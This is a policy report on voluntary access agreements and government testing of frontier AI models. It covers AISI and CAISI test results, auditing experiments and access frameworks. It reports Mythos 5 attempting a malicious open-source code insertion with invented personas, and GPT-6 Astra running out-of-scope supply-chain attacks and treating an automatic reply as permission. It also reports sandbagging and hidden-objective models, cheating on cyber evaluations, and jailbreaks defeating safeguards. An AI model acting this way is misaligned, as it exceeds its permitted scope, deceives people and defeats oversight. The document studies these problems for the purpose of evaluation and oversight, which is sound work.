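On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor may be able to check whether a company follows its own procedures without ever running the model.

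### Whether voluntary terms are good enough

Defenders of voluntary terms can point to their speed. Trump's officials designed a framework in two months, while bills to make testing mandatory were still proposals in Congress. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations without a law requiring companies to take part.

Voluntary agreements are also easy to change. NIST says it drafted the 2026 agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with AI, and CAISI revised its older agreements without waiting for Congress. A statute specifying exactly what a developer must hand over might have been out of date within a year or two.

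The argument from trust is that a law could make a company deliver a model but would struggle to make its engineers helpful when an evaluator calls about a strange result. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies in the framework may get closer cooperation with security agencies, and may also face more probing questions about how they designed and trained their models. If they answer, evaluators will learn things they couldn't learn from the model alone. Google DeepMind's work with AISI expanded over two years from testing into joint research, which is consistent with cooperation deepening over time. However, Isaac and Larter work for the company, and nobody knows what it would have shared under a legal duty.

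The Congressional Research Service warns that voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the government defines covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Voluntary terms also give evaluators a reason to soften their public reports, because a developer could respond to a harsh one by withholding its next model. An administration can also abandon what it or its predecessor set up. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says that executive measures "can be undone as easily as they are made".

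Other critics doubt that the American terms are voluntary. Ropes & Gray warns that companies could come to feel they must comply with the review windows and the list of trusted partners. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan much the same.

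As proof, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the government's move against Anthropic's Fable model and the restricted launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, both in June 2026. OpenAI went along with the restriction but said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

When nothing is enforceable, the terms can be both too weak to guarantee access and too strong to refuse. A company that wants the government's goodwill may feel unable to say no to a request, while a company that cares less about it can ignore one. An evaluator can't plan her work around either response.

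Much of the harm comes from secrecy, and voluntary agreements don't have to be secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, complained that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies can read it. Representative Lori Trahan wants frontier AI overseen by a civilian agency whose work people can see and question. The US government could fix part of the problem without a new law by publishing how much notice evaluators get, whether they receive versions of models with safeguards off, and what they may publish. Britain publishes its memoranda, but they are the vaguest of the documents, and companies may be willing to sign publicly only terms that commit them to very little.

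In the table, "not public" means the answer may be in an unpublished text, and "not stated" means the published text does not include it.

| Document | Access and timing | Safeguards-off versions | Who may take part | Publishing results | Legal force and exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 (since renegotiated) | Major new models, before and after release | Not public | The US institute | Not public | Voluntary; exit terms not public |
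| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Evaluation before and after release; length not public | Frequent in practice; any duty not public | CAISI and evaluators from across government | Not public | Voluntary; exit terms not public |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Covered models, up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Not stated | The federal government | Subject to nondisclosure rules | Voluntary for developers; no exit terms stated |
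| White House framework, August 2026, as reported | Closed models near release, for up to 30 days | Not public | Officials from various agencies | Not public | Voluntary; exit terms not public |
| DSIT with Anthropic, February 2025 | Continued research collaboration; no model promised | Not stated | AISI | Not stated | Not binding; no exit terms stated |
| DSIT with OpenAI, July 2025 | Possible sharing of technical information; no model promised | Not stated | AISI | Not stated | Not binding; no exit terms stated |
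| DSIT with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" to frontier models; timing not stated | Not stated | AISI | Not stated; joint publications under the separate research memorandum | Not binding; runs for 36 months; no early exit terms stated |

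## What the institutes learned from early tests

The agreements leave much unspecified, but developers have let both institutes test many of their models. In several of the published tests, experts who waited a few weeks for the public release and used the ordinary version probably wouldn't have found the same things, more often because of the safeguards than because of the delay.

### The tests of 2024 and 2025

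AISI began testing models before release sometime between October 2023 and February 2024. In May 2024, it published its first technical results, which came from five models that the public already used and that AISI didn't name.

Later that year the British and American institutes jointly tested two unreleased models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They published their report on Sonnet on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model on 22 October. Their report on o1 followed on 18 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released the full model on 5 December. The developers may have had the findings before launch, but everyone else got them afterward.

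In July 2025 CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two. A skilled attacker could have used them to control the systems the agent could access during a session and to impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI's staff at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit either flaw, and a minister briefed at that stage would have heard that the flaws were harmless. After more work the staff built an attack that succeeded about half the time.

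CAISI's early access to ChatGPT Agent helped its staff understand how the product was built, but they found the flaws in the released version. They tested it with its protections on to see whether an attacker could get past them.

AISI did similar work on the safeguards that stop Anthropic's and OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits "in-depth model access", including tools and safeguard details that the companies don't publish.

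AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, covered two years of such tests. Computer Weekly reported that AISI's testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried. But over a few generations of models, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model break its rules on many different requests, rose from minutes to several hours. A newcomer could have found flaws in the latest safeguards, but measuring how much they had improved required tests of the earlier ones.

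### Mythos and the 32-step attack

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave the model only to technology vendors, so they could find and fix software flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

AISI tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that The New York Times described. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish it. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on a separate set of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

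Mythos Preview failed on another network, Cooling Tower, which imitates the systems that run industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office computers that come first, so AISI didn't conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

Despite the success, AISI wouldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network, because The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It predicted that undefended networks would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and said it would build harder ones.

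In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many successes as the first version had. With so few attempts, a difference of this size could easily be luck. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent for the first version and from about 26 to 88 per cent for the second.

The same problem affects comparisons between companies. On 30 April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved 71.4 per cent of the hardest puzzles, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. Earlier that month, AISI had put Mythos Preview at 73 per cent. The tasks or the runs may have changed, but the 4.4-point difference between Mythos Preview's two scores is larger than the 2.8-point gap between the models. It is safer to say that both models were very good than to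 rank them. GPT-5.5 also became the second model to finish one of AISI's multi-step attacks, and it took under 11 minutes to solve a puzzle that might take a human expert 12 hours.

Nobody could have run the April test without being given access by Anthropic, however skilled they were. Of the published tests, this one most clearly supports the argument for early access.

### What went wrong in July

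In July 2026 AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks, one old and one new, to compare the networks. It gave the models access to the live internet so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block help with hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes both choices as standard in its cyber tests at the time, so the filters were probably off for Mythos Preview as well.

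In 112 of the runs, the models kept to the task. In the other ten, they took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone, but wrote that several attempts had nearly succeeded and that human vigilance had stopped them.

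Nine runs in 43 isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude the task had no permitted solution. OpenAI adds that AISI hadn't told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet.

AISI noticed the unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It published an account a week later. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, praised the lessons AISI drew, according to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

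Neither model was new by then. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* dates from June 2026, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a restricted group the same month. But AISI says the versions it tested weren't for sale, and that there was no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing. Experts who used the ordinary versions may have had no chance to see this behaviour.

The incident also complicates the argument that access keeps experts competent. AISI's staff had worked with some of the newest models for months. They had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for an earlier generation of models, and AISI admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Even people who use the models every day can therefore rely on an outdated judgement if they don't recheck it.

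### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI designed its next published test to find out how common this behaviour was without putting anyone at risk. The test used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole computing environment, including the internet. Any company the agent attacks or programmer it deceives is therefore simulated too.

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, again with the cyber classifiers off. OpenAI introduced the model in *GPT-6 Astra* on 3 September 2026, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) appeared on 28 September.

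A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. GPT-6 Astra completed one outside the permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local systems were in scope, but Astra still sometimes attacked other systems.

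Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

AISI thinks the test's main weakness is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. It says only that the model might try the same thing outside a simulation.

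OpenAI had reached almost the opposite result. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, it built its own test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its permitted scope. At the launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, had done so 48 per cent of the time and that GPT-6 Astra never had. An adviser relying on that announcement would have told her minister that the new model was much better than the old one at staying within scope, whereas AISI's test suggests that it was worse.

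The tests differ in design, so both results may be correct. But learning that the result depends on the test required a second test, run by someone outside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on launch day, includes sections on AISI's work, so this isn't a case of concealment.

Outsiders could have begun running similar simulations in September, once they could use Astra, but only on a version with safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in its set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, while GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59 per cent. If the public version of Astra had attacked fewer targets than Sol, a tester couldn't have told whether it was less inclined to attack or just had better filters.

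### Zero Energy

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, the hardest network it had built so far. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's defences.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and automated protection on individual machines. Unlike in The Last Ones, AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find, so nobody knew in advance that a way in existed.

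The model had to take control of the research section and prove it had done so by producing a hash, the scrambled form in which a computer stores a password. The hash serves the same purpose as the random string on the payroll server in the invented break-in. The model started with a network connection but no login details, and AISI told it only the goal.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem ended its twelfth run early, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve runs are enough to be fairly convincing, since 12 successes in 12 runs give a 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate of about 74 to 100 per cent.

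GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run to solve Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, which is the source of the five-hour figure in many press reports. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, which draws on AISI's technical report, gives median times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI was struck by how the models worked as well as by their score. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. According to Help Net Security, the institute hadn't seen this behavior on any earlier network.

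AISI gave a long list of reasons for caution:

- The models' safeguards were off.
- No security team, human or AI, was watching the network or responding to the attack.
- One of the usual Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems, so it was unlike most companies' networks.
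- A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended.

The last of these matters most because the mistake meant the test began from what AISI calls "assumed compromise", as if an attacker had already got past the outer defences. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the models could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

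On the other hand, the test may understate what AI can do. AISI thinks that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human helper could have improved the results, and calls them "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post. The NCSC's Peter Haigh pointed out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. But in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

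AISI had learned from July. It kept the internet off throughout and monitored the models' actions separately.

Both models were public when the results came out. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks earlier, with tighter limits on hacking, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the model's system card on 21 November. AISI may have started its runs before then, but it could have got this result without early access, as long as it had a version that would attempt the attack.

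### Why AISI was surprised

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told the Guardian, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute had raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, but progress still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

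The configuration mistake might explain part of this. AISI made its prediction about the network it meant to build, and the one it built was easier. But GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed every time, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

Hard tests also take so long to build that the models change in the meantime. If the four-month doubling trend held, the tasks that models can complete became about 2.4 times as long during the five months it took to build Zero Energy. Designers have to design for a model that nobody has trained yet, and months of practice on the current one may not help them much.

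A sceptic could reasonably say that early access doesn't seem to give experts much foresight. AISI had more access than almost anyone outside the companies, yet it may have forecast no better than someone with only a graph of past results. Its April forecast that undefended networks would soon be too easy was right, but that was the safer prediction.

However, AISI did find out it was wrong. Three months earlier, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, had concluded that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Irregular's targets may have been tougher and AISI's models began partly inside the network. But an adviser who had only the September assessment might still be telling people that hardened networks were safe from GPT-6 Astra. Without a model to test,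 she would have trouble checking that belief, just as Harry Collins kept his outdated belief about the wind until he went to some trouble to check it.

So AISI's surprise counts against the idea that hands-on access lets experts predict what is coming, but it supports the more modest idea that access helps them correct themselves within months. A quick correction is very useful to a minister deciding whether companies should patch their networks this winter, but less useful to one planning a law that will take three years to come into force.

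### What each finding depended on

The table gives a rough judgement of whether each result depended on early access to the model, on the removal of safeguards, or on neither.

| Test | Early access | Removed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, joint US–UK tests, 2024 | For timing only; both models were on sale before the reports appeared | Unclear |
| ChatGPT Agent, CAISI, 2025 | Helpful, but CAISI found the flaws in the released product | No |
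| Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological safeguards, AISI, 2025 | Probably not; AISI relied on unpublished details of the safeguards | No; AISI was testing the safeguards themselves |
| Claude Mythos Preview, AISI, April and May 2026 | Yes; the model was not on general sale | Probably |
| The 122 runs, AISI, July 2026 | Probably not; the developers had already announced both models | Probably |
| GPT-6 Astra in simulation, AISI, September 2026 | For timing only; the model was public before the report appeared | Probably; the filters are designed to block such attacks |
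| Zero Energy, AISI, December 2026 | No; both models were public when AISI reported | Almost certainly |

Only the Mythos Preview result clearly depended on having a model that the public couldn't get. Removing safeguards probably mattered in all four tests from 2026. A government could therefore have learned much of this by getting versions without safeguards on release day, though it couldn't have warned anyone beforehand. It would still have needed the developers' cooperation, except for open-weight models such as Kimi K3, a Chinese model that the two institutes tested together in July 2026.

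These cases are a biased sample. The institutes choose what to publish, and dramatic results are probably more likely to be published than dull ones. The public knows the details of only a few of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations. AISI also has an interest in showing that its access is worth having, and called the July behaviour "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". In its favour, AISI disclosed that incident even though its own mistakes had contributed to it.

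Some scores may also overstate hacking skill. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability.

The most serious gap is the lack of a control group. Nobody gave the same questions to an equally good team that had only the public versions, so the judgements in the table are inferences about what such a team would have missed. AISI could fill part of this gap with little extra work. Before its next big test, it could recruit a group of outside experts, give half of them a few weeks with the model, ask them all to predict the result, and publish both sets of predictions next to its own.

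## How findings change with the depth of access

The institutes' published tests have no control group, but researchers have run controlled experiments on the related question of how much testers gain from seeing inside a model. In most of these experiments, one group trains a flaw into a model and another group tries to find it with varying levels of access. The organisers know what the flaw is, so they can tell whether the extra access helped.

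### Auditing games

In March 2025 Marks and colleagues published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, an experiment in which four teams investigated the same model. The researchers had given the model a secret goal, to earn high scores in training by means its designers didn't intend, and had trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team with only API access failed.

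The result fits what Casper and colleagues argued in 2024, that API access is not enough for a rigorous audit. But only one team was limited to the API, and it may have been weaker or less lucky than the others. The other teams got both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. A government that got the weights without the data might do no better than the team that failed.

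AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI later ran a harder game, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A model sandbags when it hides what it can do, for example by failing the invented break-in on purpose.

One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they scored well below their real ability under certain conditions. A second team of three or four people had to identify those two. For the first 160 person-hours, the testers could question the models and measure their activations, but they couldn't train them. With this access, they judged only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three models that didn't sandbag and trusted Cedar, which did, writing that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

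The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They correctly identified Cedar as a sandbagger and one of the honest models as honest, but they lost confidence in their correct verdict on the other sandbagger. They ended with two of the five models right, while a coin toss for each model would average 2.5.

The researchers did restore a sandbagging model's full ability by training it on a single correct answer to a test question. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so it was better for recovering a hidden ability than for proving that a model had hidden one. Recovering the ability may be enough for a government, which mostly wants to know whether a model can, for example, break into a payroll server. Taylor and colleagues think the testers would probably have caught the second sandbagger too if they'd had time to train it on the right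 task.

The game involved one team and five models, and the team had more time as well as more access in the second phase. Still, the results suggest that permission to train a model can be more useful than permission to look at its activations.

### When a look inside helps

Human testers are expensive and can't repeat a test once they know the answer, so most of the larger experiments use AI agents as testers. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They gave an AI investigator a different tool each time and counted how often it identified the right behaviour.

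With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The three best tools raised this to between 52 and 58 per cent without internal access, by using a second AI model to write many varied prompts, including some that supplied the first words of the tested model's reply. Tools that read or altered the activations raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but made the investigator slightly worse on the models with the most effective training against confessing. One tool that was supposed to make models more honest led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

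Without the second model to write prompts, the three best tools helped the investigator no more than plain chat did, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered one of these tools, the investigator never used it. This is some evidence that access does little for a tester who doesn't know how to use it, though the tester here was an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a person might have explored the tools more.

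In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at when internal tools help. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a secret rule. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave a false explanation, and some were not trained to explain themselves. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were truthful, asking for one worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, tools that trace which facts drove a decision raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other popular internal tools gave no reliable benefit.

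How much internal access helps also depends on what the tester wants to know. Goyal and colleagues trained small programs to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied how much of the model each program could access and how many of the model's outputs it received.

The first audit measured whether a model treats two groups of people differently on average. Internal access added very little, because an auditor can measure this difference from the model's outputs and mainly needs enough of them.

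In another audit, Goyal and colleagues checked whether a company had passed on its model's real answer or swapped in the answer to a different question. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no outputs did no better than chance, however many she collected. This is worrying for anyone who tests through a company's API and has to trust that the replies are genuine. However, the study used tiny models, much simpler than a chatbot.

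The last audit tested programs that detect lies by four open-weight language models. The score is the chance that a program ranks a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program given 3,000 replies but no internal layers averaged 0.90, while one given 100 replies and one internal layer averaged 0.92. Thirty times as much data nearly made up for the missing layer, and further layers added almost nothing. But when Goyal and colleagues tested the programs with full access on kinds of lies that weren't in their training data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. A real evaluator doesn't know in advance what kind of lie to look for, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

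All of these experiments share the weakness that the flaws are artificial. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) audited 163 models that they had trained to give biased medical answers. All three of their internal tools helped an AI auditor find a racial bias, but one made it worse at finding an age bias. They also retrained 80 of the Pando models by a different method and found that the originals had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation. One of the internal tools improved most on the models that recovered the most of this ability. Experiments on damaged models may therefore be a poor guide to how much access would help with an undamaged one.

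### Access and skill

Some questions about a model are very hard to answer through an API, and these seem to include whether it is hiding an ability. This is a good reason for governments to want internal access. It is weaker evidence that experts lose their competence without it, because these experiments varied only what testers could see or do, and none compared testers who had practised recently with testers who hadn't. An expert who can't detect sandbagging through an API may be as skilled as ever, and Taylor's testers couldn't detect it reliably even with internal access.

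Experts can also practise these techniques without a developer's permission, since every experiment described here after the one by Marks and colleagues used open-weight models or small models that the researchers had built. But they can't find out this way whether the techniques work on the best closed models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried full internal access on a closed model.

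### Proposed levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels so that companies and evaluators can say more exactly what they are offering or asking for. They based the levels on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't say what that means. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | What testers can do | What the company tells them | Testing time |
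|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model before release, including versions without refusals or filters, and read its reasoning | Basic facts about training data and instructions, and fuller details of safeguards | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Train the model on their own data, change how it chooses words, and see the probability of each word | How the company ran its own tests | At least 20 working days |
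| AL3 | Read all the activations, train the model in any way they like, and examine the filters directly | Detailed contents of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 working days |

Even the lowest level includes the removal of safeguards, which probably mattered in all four of AISI's 2026 tests. It also requires at least 20 working days, or four weeks, which is only slightly less than the 30-day maximum in the American executive order. In practice, AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed.

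Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for companies today, partly because companies have already offered pieces of it. OpenAI, for instance, has let outsiders train a model on their own data. The sandbagging game somewhat supports making AL2 the next goal, since AL2 includes the kind of training that recovered the hidden abilities. However, Charnock and colleagues worked from public information, and companies may privately give some evaluators more or less access than that information suggests.

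Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a different scale in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Its four levels grade how far outsiders can trust an audit of a whole company, including its security and internal use of models. Auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lowest level, but could rule out any serious deception by the company at the highest.

The best outside assessments today reach only the lowest of these four levels. Most fall short of it and use only public information and products that anyone can buy. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, and say that the top two aren't yet feasible. Several of them work for organisations that test or audit AI, which would gain from a larger market for audits. Their scale also shows a limit of model access, since an evaluator with every weight and activation could still miss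 that the company is using a more dangerous model internally.

### Theft, leaks and secure access

Companies have good reasons to be careful, because deeper access makes theft and leaks easier. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who sees the probability a model gives each word can work out details of its design, such as its size. A dishonest evaluator could use a version that doesn't refuse requests to plan a real cyberattack. Honest evaluators who test models for several companies may also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. This know-how is much the same tacit knowledge that makes them good evaluators, so a company can't easily help them evaluate well without also giving them knowledge that could leak.

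The Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, tried to sort out which kinds of access carry which risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) published the result as *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, after three workshops and interviews that involved 39 experts in all. It centres on a matrix that sets six types of access, from asking the model questions to using the company's computing infrastructure, against seven risks:

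- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with the model
- ways round its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

Each combination has a severity rating. A company deciding whether to let evaluators read activations could look up the ratings for model internals, see which risks the experts thought most serious, and choose protections against those. The framework also assigns responsibility for each protection to the company, the evaluator or both.

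The ratings are expert opinion, since few, if any, thefts through evaluators are publicly known. Google supported the project, although RUSI says the views are the authors' own. Hurel and colleagues considered access only by evaluation companies and independent researchers, not by government regulators. Many of the same risks would apply to AISI or CAISI, but a government institute can add protections that a small research group can't, such as security clearances.

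Many of the available protections are ordinary. The company can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators run internal tests through a special API. It can issue accounts that expire, log everything the evaluators do, and have them sign confidentiality agreements. For the most sensitive material, evaluators can work in a secure room on the company's premises, as inspectors and auditors do in other industries.

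But a secure room doesn't guarantee useful access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and let OpenAI remove any non-public information from their report. They also couldn't query the main model involved, so they had less access to it than a tester with an API would have had.

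Newer tools let evaluators run computations on data they can't see. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that can run a test on a model and release only the result. The company's weights and the evaluators' questions both stay private. This might in principle suit the classified American tests, where both sides have secrets to protect. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a statement about its model is true without revealing the model. Charnock and colleagues say that these tools probably need to become more efficient at large computations before companies can rely on them widely, and that secure enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

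These tools may protect companies well without teaching evaluators much. In the invented break-in, if an enclave had released the score but not the logs, the evaluator would not have seen the stray file or the refusals, and would have had no practice in spotting such problems.

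## What compute adds and what it costs

A tester who is allowed to query a model, train it or inspect its internals still needs computers to do so. She can use them in three ways, and a developer's API supports only part of this work.

| Use of compute | Example | Does a developer's API cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model through long tests | A hundred attempts at the office break-in | Yes, and the tester usually pays by the amount of text |
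| Training the model further to bring out what it can do | Training a suspected sandbagger on one correct answer | Only if the developer sells training as a service, on its own terms |
| The institute's own experiments | Reading activations, or building a model with a hidden flaw to practise on | No; the institute needs weights and chips |

When a tester uses an API, the model runs on the developer's chips or those of its cloud supplier. The tester's own machines only have to run the scaffold and the simulated network. A government can therefore buy compute for an open-weight model from any supplier, but it can get compute for a closed model only if the developer agrees to sell it.

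### How a bigger budget changes the score

Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens a run can use. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of an English word. The totals get large because the model rereads its earlier work before each step. In the invented break-in, if the record of that work grew steadily to 100,000 tokens by the 300th command, the run would use about 15 million tokens. A limit of 2.5 million, which AISI has used for many of its hacking puzzles, would stop the run after about 120 commands.

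For years token limits did little harm, because models got stuck early and extra tokens didn't help. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with Irregular in March 2026, found that models from November 2025 made good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allowed. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

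AISI followed this in July with a research briefing, *More compute, more capability*. The main study behind it, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), ran 12 models on seven sets of tests. The models came from Anthropic and OpenAI and were released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each model attempted each task five times under each set of conditions. When a model's record of its work grew too long, the software replaced the older part with a summary so the model could continue.

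The gains varied a great deal between subjects. The table gives the average gain over the usual budget on the five tests outside cybersecurity.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
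| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software results look small partly because evaluators already allow large token budgets for software tasks. The medical result is more informative, since using 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see if it crashes.

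Models can keep getting better at hacking as they use more tokens. On AISI's 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. When a model is still improving at the limit, its score is only a lower bound on what it can do with more compute.

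In March, AISI described the curve as roughly logarithmic, which means that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. It gave the example of a model that might succeed 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. If the success rate follows a logarithmic curve between those points, then with a budget of *t* million tokens it is about

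5 + 5.4 × log₂(*t*/2) per cent.

| Budget (tokens) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% |
| 4 million | 10% |
| 16 million | 21% |
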